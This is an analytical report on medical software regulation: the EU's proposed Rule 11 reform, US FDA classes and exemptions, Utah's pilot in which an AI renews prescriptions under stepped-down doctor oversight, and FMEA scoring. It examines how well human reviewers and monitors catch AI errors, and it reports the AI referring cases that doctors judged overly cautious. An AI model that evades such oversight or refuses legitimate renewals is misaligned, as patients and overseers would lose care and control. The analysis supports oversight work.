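In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a new Rule 11 in a wider reform of the regulation. An evaluation of the existing system had found unnecessary costs, administrative bottlenecks and delays in patients' access to devices (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Nada Alkhayat, a policy officer at the Commission, said the new rule should match classes more closely to clinical risk and the international grid, and keep software with little effect on patients out of the high classes. *EU Commission MDR/IVDR includes changes to medical device software classification* (Al-Faruque, 2026) also reports that Alkhayat admitted a grid is very hard to put into legal wording.

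The text in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation* (2025) makes class I the starting point, unless the output is for a disease or condition:

- **Class III:** in a critical situation with a risk of causing death or irreversible deterioration.
- **Class IIb:** in a serious situation with a risk of causing serious deterioration or surgery, or to drive care decisions in a critical situation.
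- **Class IIa:** in a non-serious situation, to drive care decisions in a serious situation, or to inform them in a critical or serious one.

Read literally, this leaves nothing in class I, because every situation is critical, serious or non-serious. The text could even raise some products' classes. The class III condition doesn't mention the software's role, so it could cover a program that only lists treatment options for a heart attack. Today's guidance would put that program in class IIa. The program also fits the text's IIa condition, but the highest class prevails when several conditions apply.

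The Commission probably meant the phrases that mention only a situation to cover software that treats or diagnoses, as in the grid's first column. On that reading, only two cells of the table above would change. Software that drives or informs decisions in non-serious situations would move from IIa to I. The table would still not match the grid exactly, because software that informs decisions in serious situations would stay in IIa, while the grid puts it in the lowest category.

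People who work with these rules have come to opposite conclusions about the draft. deGRANDSON, a consultancy, tells clients that the vast majority of standalone medical software will become class I. COCIR's *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* (2026) concludes that class I appears to be impossible. The digital industry association Bitkom (2026) also doubts that the draft achieves its aim. COCIR is a trade association for makers of medical imaging and health IT, and its members, like Bitkom's, would benefit from a larger class I. Their interest doesn't affect the logic, though, and a literal reading of the draft supports them.

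### "Inform", "drive" and "risk of causing"

COCIR objects mainly to the words "inform" and "drive". Their international definitions overlap, and it isn't clear whether software has to offer several options to count as informing a decision. If it does, most current software would count as driving decisions, since it usually gives a single conclusion. COCIR argues that this vagueness was tolerable while both categories required review by a notified body, but that under the new rule the choice between them would determine whether a product stays in class I.

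The draft doesn't support that last claim. In serious and non-serious situations, "inform" and "drive" lead to the same class under either reading. They lead to different classes only in critical situations, where the choice can be between IIa and IIb, both of which require a notified body. If the Commission's probable meaning prevails, the boundary of class I will depend on other words. A maker whose software identifies a mild skin condition could avoid outside review by writing that it "aids diagnosis" instead of "diagnoses", or by describing a borderline condition as non-serious. COCIR is therefore right to worry about wording, though it focuses on the wrong pair of words.

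"Risk of causing" is also unclear. COCIR points out that it could refer to the risk from the software's output, the disease, the surrounding situation or the whole chain of events that follows. Consider a program that suggests which patients with chest pain should have an extra test. The disease can kill, so the program might belong in class III. But if doctors would order the test anyway, a wrong suggestion adds little danger. Judging that added danger means estimating whether people would notice and correct the error, which the draft doesn't require.

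If legislators leave these terms undefined, a committee will have to define them later in guidance. COCIR objects that this would recreate the uncertainty the reform was supposed to remove.

COCIR would replace "inform" and "drive" with a test of whether a healthcare professional oversees the output:

| Patient's situation | Without professional oversight | With professional oversight |
|---|---|---|
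| Critical | III | IIa |
| Serious | IIb | IIa |
| Non-serious | I | I |

One advantage of this is that an inspector can check whether a doctor sees each result before anyone acts on it and can reject it. The proposal also says oversight must be "real and effective, not merely nominal or retrospective". But it sets no minimum catch rate and doesn't require makers to measure the rate. It also accepts a doctor who never reviews individual results and instead watches a dashboard for declining performance, which is after-the-fact review and can't stop the first wrong dose.

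The reduction is also large. Under COCIR's table, professional oversight of software for a critical condition lowers the class by two steps, whereas in the grid, changing software from diagnosing to aiding diagnosis lowers its category by one. COCIR places software that helps professionals detect strokes on brain scans in class IIa, but stroke analysis was one of the international forum's examples for its highest category. COCIR presents its approach as closer to the forum's 2025 document, but that document recommends categorising software before counting any risk controls. Because the test is whether the maker *intends* professional oversight, a sentence in the instructions could still lower the class.

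### Lighter checks within each class

The reform would also reduce what notified bodies do. For classes IIa and IIb, they would assess the technical file of a representative device, and for IIa they would no longer have to examine how the maker designed it. They could assess more devices if they found cause for concern. Certificates would no longer expire after five years, but periodic reviews would continue.

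Annual audits could become biennial if earlier audits went well and data from use raised no concerns. This saves effort where users notice and report failures, but where they don't, a lack of reported problems is weak evidence that there are none. The Commission could address this by making the longer interval depend on a test of how often users detect errors.

TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte* warns that fewer independent checks would create safety gaps. It suggests reducing the effort and cost of inspection only for makers with a proven record of quality and safety. The association represents German inspection companies, including notified bodies that earn money from the checks it defends.

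The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its negotiating position on 8 December 2026. The European Parliament's public health committee has approved amendments that largely keep the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027, according to a progress note (Council of the EU, 2026). The current Rule 11 applies until the two institutions agree on a text and that text takes effect.

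### How the United States assigns classes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts types of medical device into three classes by the controls needed to make them reasonably safe and effective. Class I devices need only general controls, such as registration and injury reporting. Class II devices also need special controls, such as performance standards for that type of device. Class III devices normally need premarket approval, which requires the maker to submit evidence on the individual product.

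The FDA assigns a class to each device type, and a maker looks for the type that matches its product. Makers have less room to classify their own products than in Europe, but they still write the intended use and choose which existing product to compare theirs with. Most class II devices reach the market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the maker shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. A separate route, De Novo, covers new types of device with low or moderate risk.

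*Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI* (Kim, 2026) reports that the FDA has authorised more than 1,200 AI devices, 96% of them through 510(k). Kim argues that substantial equivalence, the standard for 510(k) clearance, makes no sense for machine learning. The objection has some merit, because two models with the same purpose can fail on different patients, and about a third of the AI devices cleared this way derive from products without AI. But Kim overstates the case by describing 510(k) as designed to eliminate safety and efficacy testing, since the FDA can and does ask for performance data when it compares products.

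### The decision-support exemption

Some software that advises clinicians is not a medical device under US law at all. Congress created this exemption in 2016, with four conditions:

1. The software doesn't analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests and monitoring equipment.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a healthcare professional, not a patient.
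4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

The fourth condition concerns transparency, which the international grid leaves out of its categories. US law treats the professional's ability to recognise a bad recommendation as a reason to exempt the software from device regulation altogether. The FDA's 2022 guidance excluded software for time-critical decisions from this exemption, partly because a hurried clinician is more likely to accept whatever the software suggests.

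That guidance also excluded software that gives one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed this, and it no longer intends to enforce device requirements against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This removes a reason to add poor options to a list just to escape regulation. But a clinician who sees a single answer has nothing to compare it with, so more depends on whether they actually review the basis for it.

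Giving people the opportunity to review a recommendation is weak evidence that they will review it. In Wauters's game about approving agents' commands, most players allowed a harmful script whose contents were visible just above the prompt. Clinicians have more training and more at stake, but the exemption doesn't require makers to test how many wrong recommendations clinicians catch.

The two systems can therefore treat the same program differently. Software that reads a patient's record and recommends a drug to a doctor, with its reasons, may be exempt in the United States but need assessment by a notified body in Europe. If the program analysed a scan instead, it would lose the US exemption, however clear its reasons were.

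### Wording as a lever

In Europe, a device's class depends on its intended purpose. Under the Medical Device Coordination Group's guidance, intended purpose also determines whether software is a medical device at all, and the risk of harm, even from a malfunction, is not a criterion. A hospital messaging service that loses an urgent test result could contribute to a death, but sending messages is not in itself a medical purpose.

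COCIR predicts that makers will use this freedom strategically when they describe their products, but it cites no maker that has done so. The law offers some protection because its definition of intended purpose covers labels, instructions, sales materials and the clinical evaluation, so a maker can't safely write "supports the clinician" in the manual and advertise automatic diagnosis.

COCIR found only three class III software products in the EU's device database in April 2026, all for programming implanted nerve stimulators. They are in class III because of the implants, so no software in the database had reached class III through Rule 11. Makers of diagnostic software for critical conditions may be avoiding class III by describing their products as decision aids. Alternatively, clinicians may really make the final decision, or few such products may exist. The database was also probably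 incomplete, because registration was not yet compulsory.

The best direct comparison of official descriptions with marketing comes from the United States. Craven (2023), in *Study*, reports that Phoebe Clark and colleagues compared the marketing of 119 devices with the public summaries of their 510(k) clearances. For 15 devices, the marketing claimed AI capabilities, but the summary mentioned none or the device wasn't on the FDA's list of AI devices. Another eight were borderline, with phrases such as "smart" or "predictive analytics". The other 96 were consistent.

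These mismatches show that a device's marketing and its regulatory description can diverge without anyone correcting the difference, but they don't show that anyone obtained a lower risk class. A summary can omit a technical detail that the FDA knew about, and a company may call ordinary statistics AI to increase sales. Clark and colleagues suggested unclear submission formats and outdated guidance as possible causes, and said they weren't accusing developers of selling unsafe devices. In a commentary on the study, Nigam Shah and colleagues warned that developers might learn that misleading claims carry no penalty.

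More recent evidence concerns what the public record leaves out. In 2025, researchers published an analysis of the decision summaries for 691 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by July 2023:

| Item | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No study design reported | 323 | 47% |
| No sample size reported | 368 | 53% |
| No demographic information reported | 660 | 96% |
| Safety assessment reported | 195 | 28% |
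| Specific risks to health reported | 42 | 6% |

The FDA sees more than it publishes, so a gap in a summary doesn't mean the maker skipped the test. But a hospital that relies on the summary often can't tell how serious an error would be or how easily its staff would notice one. An outside researcher checking a device's risk class would have the same problem.

The researchers also found 489 reports of adverse events, including 30 injuries and one death, involving only 36 of the devices. The other 655 may also have caused harm that nobody reported. If a program misses a tumour on a scan and the radiologist misses it too, the patient may be diagnosed a year later without anyone connecting the delay to the software.

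Regulators could better distinguish gaming from ambiguity by having independent raters classify products from the same descriptions and comparing the results with the makers' own classes. If the wording is unclear, the raters should disagree with one another, and makers should choose too high a class about as often as too low. If the raters mostly agree and the makers' classes are consistently lower, wishful thinking or deliberate under-classification is more likely. Proving intent would take further evidence, such as sales training that teaches doctors to use the product in ways the official description leaves out.

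## Automated prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Doctronic, a company that runs an online health assistant, renews prescriptions. Under the plan, doctors first approve every renewal before it is issued, later check renewals afterward, and finally review only a sample. Seven months in, the pilot was still in the first phase, so the results so far come only from renewals that doctors reviewed in advance.

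Utah law limits prescribing to licensed professionals, but the state can waive such rules for a trial. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets the terms of one such trial. The parties signed the agreement in October 2025, although its title includes the word "Draft". It runs for 12 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 more, and either party can end it at any time.

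### What the system may renew

The system can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new drug or change a treatment plan. The agreement lists 192 drugs, ranging from vitamins and laxatives to antidepressants and blood thinners. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list leaves out controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that require routine laboratory tests. Doctors and pharmacists who reviewed the list for the state had several riskier drugs removed before launch.

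The exclusion for laboratory tests is less strict than it sounds. The list includes the diabetes drug metformin, although the memo says a kidney test is relevant to renewing it. This matters because the memo relies on the exclusion to argue that requiring full medical records would add little safety.

A renewal goes through these steps:

1. The patient proves their identity and uploads a photo of the label or pill bottle.
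2. The system looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a national record of dispensed drugs.
3. It asks whether the drug is working, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, new illnesses and any tests the patient should have had.
4. It approves the renewal or refers the case to a doctor licensed in Utah.

The system must refer a case if Surescripts shows a newer dose or schedule, information conflicts, the case falls outside clinical guidelines, or the patient may have a complication. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists can refer any renewal to one of Doctronic's doctors. The agreement also requires referral when a case exceeds "predetermined safety thresholds" for complexity, but doesn't define them. The triggers in a later Utah pilot, run by Legion, are more specific. According to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric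 Prescriptions in New Pilot*, they include signs of self-harm or mania, changes related to pregnancy, and worsening symptoms.

### How oversight steps down

| Phase | Patients | Review by doctors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal decision, before the prescription reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, after the fact |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, plus a quarterly analysis of referred cases and an annual review |

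The 250 patients are the total for the whole pilot, not for each drug class. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase 2 as a check of 10% of cases, which would be much weaker than the full review in the agreement. Under the international medical grid, the software moves from driving a decision to treating the patient when phase 1 ends.

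The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) states that the system must demonstrate consistent safety in phase 1, as well as reach 250 patients, before it can move on. However, the agreement sets no pass mark. It names three measures for phase 1: the share of requests the AI approves, how often doctors agree with it, and how often prescriptions reach the pharmacy without technical problems. Only agreement with doctors has much to do with safety, and a system that approved everything would get a perfect score on the first measure. The agreement also has no rule for returning to an earlier phase if results worsen, although the state can change or cancel the pilot.

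### What a clean record can show

Suppose doctors check 250 renewals and find nothing wrong. If each renewal has a chance p of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance of 250 correct renewals in a row is (1 − p)^250. This falls to 5% when p is about 1.2%, so 1.2% is the 95% upper bound on the error rate. For n reviews with no errors, the bound is roughly 3/n.

The calculation assumes that reviewers catch every error. If they catch only a share q, the bound becomes roughly

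3 / (q · n)

| Clean reviews | Reviewers catch every error | They catch half | They catch one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 6% | 30% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 2.4% | 12% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 0.48% | 2.4% |

Doctors checking prescriptions should do better than the testers in Anthropic's trial, who stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands, but the agreement doesn't require anyone to measure how much better. The last row corresponds to one renewal for each patient in phases 1 and 2 combined, which gives a much tighter bound on the error rate. But if the true rate were 1.2%, phase 2 would include about 12 wrong renewals, and patients could have the drugs before a doctor reviewed those renewals.

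Reviewing 250 patients also provides weaker evidence than checking 250 renewals. In the early results, the AI recommended renewal for 72% of requests. At that rate, 250 patients with one request each would yield 180 renewals, and finding no errors in them would put an upper bound of 1.7% on the error rate. Patients who request several drugs would add renewals, but a single gap in a patient's history could affect all of that patient's renewals.

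The mix of drugs matters more. If ten of the 250 patients took blood thinners and all ten renewals were correct, the error rate for blood thinners could still be as high as 26%. The agreement sorts its drugs into nine classes, so checking 250 renewals in each would take 2,250 reviews. The state could reduce that number by keeping prior approval for the dangerous classes and ending it early for vitamins.

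Under the agreement, Doctronic is also expected to keep improving the AI, including by training it on clinical outcomes, but the count doesn't restart after a change. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* describes a commentary in which Michelle Mello of Stanford warns of "scope creep", where vendors significantly change an accepted tool without facing the original level of scrutiny.

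Phase 3 might be slow to reveal such a problem. Suppose an update raises the error rate to 1% when the system is handling 1,000 renewals a month. A 5% sample has about a 40% chance of including at least one of the ten wrong renewals. If reviewers catch half of the errors they see, their chance of finding at least one that month is about 22%.

Utah has since used the same design with smaller numbers. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that an app from Nolla Health can issue first prescriptions for acne. Doctors first approve prescriptions in advance for 100 patients, then review prescriptions daily after they are issued for 500 patients, and finally check a weekly sample. The limit of 100 bounds the error rate at only 3%, but a higher error rate is easier to accept here than for heart drugs because the app covers only creams and other topical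 treatments and excludes severe acne.

### The first results

In May the state published results from the pilot's first five months. Doctors agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew. In the other 9% they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second doctor then reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one doctor found the renewal appropriate.

The record therefore includes possible errors, though a request for more information doesn't mean that the renewal would have done harm. The rise from 91% to 97% is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the second doctor saw only the disputed cases and so could overturn a mistaken objection but not catch an error that the first doctor missed. If the remaining 3% did need more information, the same rate in phase 2 would produce about 22 such renewals, assuming one renewal request per patient.

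The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a new diagnosis, the reviewer might not know anything was missing. According to Fierce Healthcare, the state has started an independent review. That review would be most useful if its reviewers could consult records the AI never saw.

The AI referred the other 28% of requests to a doctor, and doctors considered 31% of those referrals too cautious. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. The state has said it isn't in a hurry to make the AI less cautious. Tuning would make sense if these patients are waiting for drugs they need, but the AI has no record of acting alone on the cases it would start to approve.

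An earlier update covered roughly the first three months, in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident, and Doctronic rated its disagreements with doctors as "minor-to-moderate" risk at worst. The office didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits.

### Objections and changes

On 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. The board had learned of the pilot only after it began. It argued that every refill requires a new clinical assessment, and that without one, patients "may remain on outdated or suboptimal therapy for months or years".

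The state refused the next day, saying that a doctor was still reviewing every refill. This is a good reason not to stop phase 1, but it doesn't address what happens when doctors no longer approve renewals in advance. The American College of Physicians (2026) addressed this in June, arguing that agreement between the AI and doctors doesn't by itself establish safety, partly because doctors may trust software's recommendations too much. It opposes autonomous renewals until independent evidence supports them.

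In its May memo, the state makes a stronger case for the pilot by comparing it with ordinary practice. Covering doctors often approve refills from a queue with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists can already dispense some emergency refills without the prescriber's permission. Delaying refills is also dangerous, and the state cites an estimate that links missed medication to about 125,000 US deaths a year. But it concedes that a patient's history matters most in managing chronic disease, which is what the pilot covers.

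The memo went on to propose several changes:

- **Heart rhythm drugs:** remove flecainide, and on the same reasoning the rest of its class.
- **Three drugs that reduce clotting:** ask about bleeding and other warning signs before each refill, and refer the patient if any answer is yes. Require current laboratory results, a doctor's visit at about 90 days and a doctor's review twice a year after that.
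- **Steroids:** never renew short tapering courses automatically, and require a visit at 60 days for long-term prednisone.
- **Chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug:** require a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a visit at 90 days.

These proposals would come close to tiering the pilot's oversight by drug, whereas the original phases applied the same oversight to a laxative as to a blood thinner. The memo also recommended that Doctronic remove a clause denying liability for malpractice.

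The state considered requiring either a patient's full medical record or a free video appointment, but it didn't adopt its critics' position on records. It recommended only that Doctronic offer both and note why patients decline. A strict rule could exclude people without a regular doctor, who make up about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate. They are among the people the pilot might help most, but they are also less likely to have a doctor who would notice a mistake.

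The state and the board have since set up a joint working group. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene.

### Who would notice a wrong renewal

The pharmacist is the first person outside Doctronic who could stop a mistake. Each renewal is labelled as AI-generated, and the pharmacist may recognise a dangerous combination of drugs. But a wrong renewal usually looks the same as a correct one, with the same drug and dose as last time. The problem is more likely to be a change in the patient, such as declining kidney function, and fill records don't reliably include test results or new diagnoses. They may also show a prescription as active after a hospital has stopped it.

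Patients will notice the effects of some errors, such as unusual bruising from a blood thinner. They are less likely to notice a gradual change in their blood chemistry. Patients are also one of the AI's main sources of information, so the AI can miss problems they don't know about. Someone who asked for a refill and received it has little reason to suspect a mistake.

The doctor who first prescribed the drug often has the most relevant knowledge, but the agreed procedure sends the renewal straight to the pharmacy and has no step for informing that doctor. An ordinary renewal request might have prompted the doctor to order an overdue test. The agreement limits how many times a patient can renew before seeing a clinician, which somewhat limits how long an error can last. This limit is probably the pilot's most important safeguard against harms that develop slowly, and it will matter more once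 doctors stop approving renewals in advance.

Mistaken refusals are much easier to notice, because the patient leaves without a prescription and may complain. User feedback will therefore tend to push the system towards approving more. Several of the pilot's measures push the same way, including approval rate, patient satisfaction and speed. From phase 2, the state will track how often patients and pharmacists ask for a doctor, but these rates will reflect only the problems that patients and pharmacists notice.

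The state could estimate how many errors go unnoticed by reviewing renewals for patients who agree to share their full records. One doctor would judge each renewal using only the information the AI had, and another would judge it using the full record. Renewals that only the second doctor rejected would suggest how much ordinary review misses, though patients who share their records may differ from those who don't.

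## Scoring detection in factories, hospitals and cars

Utah has no measure of how many wrong renewals would go unnoticed. Engineers have tried for decades to put a number on that kind of risk, using failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). A team lists the ways a process can fail, then scores each failure for severity, occurrence and detection. The aerospace and car industries use the method widely, and hospitals adopted it in the early 1990s. Their experience suggests that detection is worth asking about, but that people's scores for it are unreliable.

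### How the scores work

The team maps the process step by step and notes the causes and effects of each possible failure. It then scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detection. Higher severity scores mean more harm, and higher occurrence scores mean more frequent failures. A high detection score means the failure is hard to notice, so the score runs in the opposite direction to d in the earlier formula for expected loss. The team multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000, and usually deals with the highest numbers first.

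What counts as detection varies. In a factory, it generally means that a check catches the bad part before it reaches the customer. The hospital studies described below asked how likely someone was to notice the failure at all. The difference is large for the office agent. Suppose its three actions all have a severity of 6 and an occurrence of 5:

| Action | Total if any noticing counts | Total if only noticing in time counts | Expected loss |
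|---|---|---|---|
| Mass email to customers | 6 × 5 × 2 = 60 | 6 × 5 × 9 = 270 | $73.00 |
| Silent change to a ledger rule | 6 × 5 × 9 = 270 | 6 × 5 × 9 = 270 | $91.00 |
| File deletion with backup | 6 × 5 × 1 = 30 | 6 × 5 × 1 = 30 | $9.75 |

In the first column of totals, the ledger change looks four and a half times as urgent as the email, although their expected losses are close. Customers quickly notice a wrong price in the email, but the firm can't take the email back. The factory meaning of detection works better here because it only counts errors noticed early enough to prevent most of the harm.

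### Why multiplying ranks misleads

Suppose a carmaker's team scores two failures. A burst brake hose is deadly but rare, so it gets 10 for severity, 3 for occurrence and 7 for detection. A rattling door panel is minor but frequent, so it gets 3, 10 and 7. Multiplying the three scores gives 210 for each failure.

Equal totals make sense only if the two failures cause the same average loss. Suppose the hose bursts in one car in 100,000 and the panel rattles in one car in ten. If a death counts as a loss of $10 million and a rattle costs $50 to fix, the hose costs an average of $100 per car and the panel costs $5.

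The scores mislead because they rank failures without measuring the distance between them. On the occurrence scale in the hospital studies, a 5 meant once every six months, an 8 meant about once a month and a 9 meant once every three or four days. Moving from 8 to 9 raises the product of the scores by an eighth, but the failure becomes about nine times as frequent. If every step on every scale stood for the same multiple, the team should add the scores instead of multiplying them, because adding the scores would be equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities.

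Because the scores are multiplied, small changes in scoring can also change the order of priorities. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) gives the example of two failures that both total 192, one with a severity of 3 (3 × 8 × 8) and the other with a severity of 8 (8 × 3 × 8). If the team raises each severity by one point, the totals become 256 and 216, so the milder failure moves ahead. A team that scores everything one point higher can even reverse a ranking. Scores of 1, 5 and 5 give a total of 25, below the 27 from three scores of 3, but with the extra points the totals are 72 and 64.

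The totals are hard to interpret. Quality Digest points out that the 1,000 possible combinations of scores produce only 120 different totals, and up to 24 combinations can share one. A total of 360 is higher than those of 862 combinations, though it sounds modest on a scale that ends at 1,000.

### A table that puts severity first

The car industry recognised some of these problems early. *Potential Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2008) is a manual for suppliers to Chrysler, Ford and General Motors from the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG), an American trade body. It advises against using the product of the scores as the main measure of risk and against setting thresholds on it. Teams also had an older rule that any failure with a severity of 9 or 10 needed attention, whatever its product.

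In June 2019, AIAG (2019) and its German counterpart, the VDA, merged their separate manuals into one handbook. According to VDA QMC's *AIAG and VDA-FMEA-Handbook* (2023), the merged handbook replaces the risk priority number with an "action priority". The team still gives three scores, but it looks up the combination in a table that rates the priority as high, medium or low. Severity affects the result most, followed by occurrence and then detection.

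Quality Digest (2020) illustrates the change with two frequent failures whose scores both multiply to 240. The first scores 10 for severity and 3 for detection, so inspectors catch nearly every case, but the few they miss can kill. The second scores 3 for severity and 10 for detection, so most cases reach customers but only annoy them. The old method rated the two equally because it used only the product of the scores, while the new table gives more weight to the lethal one.

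When a risk is rated high priority, the team must either recommend an improvement or document why the current controls are acceptable, according to Relyence's *FMEA AP (Action Priority)*. Rowzee (2020), in *Understanding AIAG-VDA's FMEA Process and Approach*, reports that American and European carmakers began requiring the method within months. SAE International (2021) added it to its standard.

Putting severity first makes sense when the possible harms range from a rattle to a death. It helps less when many actions could do similar harm and differ mainly in who would notice, as with the office agent. The detection score then provides most of the useful information but has the least influence on the result. The table also uses the same three scores as the old product, so its results still depend on how well people assign them.

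### Two hospital teams, one process

Nada Shebl, working with Bryony Dean Franklin and Nick Barber, tested whether two teams studying the same process, the use of vancomycin and gentamicin, would reach the same conclusions. These antibiotics can damage the kidneys or hearing if doctors get the dose wrong. *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)* (Shebl, 2010) gives the full results.

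Fourteen staff from a London hospital trust formed two teams of seven, each with doctors, pharmacists and nurses. Each team met four times for 90 minutes and set its scores by consensus. The same leader and facilitator guided both teams through the steps without joining the discussion.

| Result | Team 1 | Team 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Failures listed | 50 | 50 |
| Lowest and highest totals | 12 and 168 | 32 and 576 |
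| Sum of all totals | 3,589 | 11,585 |
| Sum for the 17 failures on both lists | 1,165 | 4,518 |
| Failures with a total of 168 or more | 3 | 34 |

The teams mapped the process in much the same way, but only 17 failures appeared on both lists, and none of these received the same total from both teams. The first team gave the risk of treating the wrong patient a total of 12, while the second gave it 168. No failure was in both teams' top five by total. If the hospital had acted only on totals of 200 or more, it would have acted on none of the failures the first team listed.

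Detection scores accounted for much of the gap between the teams. The second team's overall sum was 3.2 times the first team's with all three scores, and 1.7 times without detection. Dividing each team's sum by the same sum without detection gives a weighted average detection score of about 2.9 for the first team and 5.6 for the second. On the shared failures, the difference in severity scores was also statistically significant, but the difference in occurrence scores was not.

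This comparison covered only two teams studying one process, and their members had different backgrounds. One team included a laboratory manager and the other had four pharmacists. Shebl thinks this may explain some of the differences, and better-matched teams might have agreed more. But hospitals rarely have two matched teams, so the priorities will depend on who is free to attend.

### Comparing the scores with real incidents

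Shebl and colleagues then compared the teams' lists with the trust's incident database for January 2006 to January 2009. Of 52 incidents involving the two antibiotics, 22 were relevant to the process the teams had studied. The teams had anticipated the type of failure in 13 of them. Seven of the other nine involved missed doses, which neither team had listed, although they were the most common type of incident in the database. In the remaining two, doctors prescribed the wrong route for giving the drug.

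The scores didn't match the records well either. Staff had reported no harm or minor harm in every incident, whereas the teams gave most of the matching failures a severity between 5 and 7. The teams expected most failures to recur at least monthly, while the staff who reported them typically expected about one a year. Shebl and colleagues found no significant correlation between the two sets of scores for either severity or probability.

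This is weaker evidence against the teams than it looks, because they were judging how much harm a failure might do, while the database recorded what happened to one patient. Incident databases also miss most errors. Shebl and colleagues cite research in which a reporting system picked up only about 6% of the adverse events that reviewers found in patient records, so a failure could happen every month and appear in the database once a year.

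In the thesis, Shebl also uses the database to judge the detection scores. Shebl concludes that the teams overestimated how hard failures were to detect, since staff had reported similar ones. But a few reports show only that staff sometimes notice a failure, not how often they miss it.

Comparing the teams' occurrence scores with measured failure rates gave a less damning result. Shebl collected data from the hospital laboratory on five kinds of monitoring failure. One estimate matched the measured rate, two were too low, and in two cases the measured rate lay between the two teams' estimates. Scores and measured rates were positively related overall, but with only five comparisons the relationship wasn't statistically significant.

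### Later evidence from hospitals

Ashley and Armitage (2010), in *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, found that scores also varied widely between members of the same team, and that different ways of combining those scores produced different priorities. They suggest that consensus may work best because people have to explain their reasons. But the first team reached its score of 12 for treating the wrong patient by consensus, so discussion doesn't guarantee a sensible result.

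Averaging is quicker but can hide an important disagreement. The rating advice in Mississippi State University's *PFMEA Severity Occurence Detection Criteria* would turn scores of 2 and 6 into a 4, which neither rater believes. In *Real-time gated proton therapy*, a study of a cancer treatment, individual raters' totals ranged from 1 to 300, while the averages across all the medical physicists and radiation therapists ranged from 7 to 142. Averaging inevitably narrows the range somewhat, but a single high score may come from the only person who knows that a check doesn't work.

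Hospitals disagree on how high a total must be to require action. *Use of Failure Mode and Effect Analysis Methods*, a review of work in children's hospitals, lists cut-offs of 65, 150 and 212.5 in different studies. Some of the variation comes from different scoring scales, since the hospital with the lowest cut-off scored severity from 1 to 5.

The method also takes a lot of time. Westgard (2012), in *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?*, quotes an estimate by Franklin, Shebl and Barber of 96 staff hours per analysis, based on eight people attending eight meetings of an hour and a half. An organisation could spend that long on a class of agent actions, such as all changes to the ledger, but not on each action.

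*Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* suggests that even hospitals that want to use the method struggle to find time for it. Over six months, staff in children's and adolescent care proposed 19 analyses and completed eight. They dropped seven for lack of time, and in three more cases the person responsible thought the analysis unnecessary. That person was always in charge of the unit or process concerned, so the hospital relied on a form of self-classification before anyone had scored any failures.

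The meetings may be worth having without the scores. Shebl, Franklin and colleagues (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis*, interviewed 21 medicines-safety leads in UK hospitals, who described the process as structured but subjective. One, quoted in Westgard QC's *Pop Quiz*, warned that "you can get caught up on just the score". Shebl and colleagues would keep the step where staff from different professions map a process together, but see no need to score the possible failures. That may suit a hospital with a short list of problems to fix, but an organisation that has to divide limited review time among thousands of agent actions still needs some way to rank them.

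### What a two-axis matrix can rank

Many organisations use a simpler tool, the risk matrix, which combines a probability band with a severity band and leaves out detection. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) analyses how well these matrices reproduce the ranking that exact figures would give.

A small matrix shows both what works and what doesn't. It splits probability at 50% and harm at $5,000, with a maximum harm of $10,000. A risk is high if it falls in the upper band on both axes, low if it falls in the lower band on both, and medium otherwise. Every high risk has an expected loss of at least $2,500, and no low risk exceeds that figure, so the matrix always ranks high and low risks correctly against each other. Medium risks, however, can have expected losses anywhere from almost nothing to $5,000. Consider three risks:

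| Probability | Harm | Expected loss | Matrix rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | $500 | $350 | Medium |
| 40% | $3,500 | $1,400 | Low |
| 5% | $7,000 | $350 | Medium |

The risk with the lowest rating has four times the expected loss of the other two. A manager who started with the two risks rated medium would get both comparisons with the lowest-rated risk wrong, while tossing a coin would get about half of them right.

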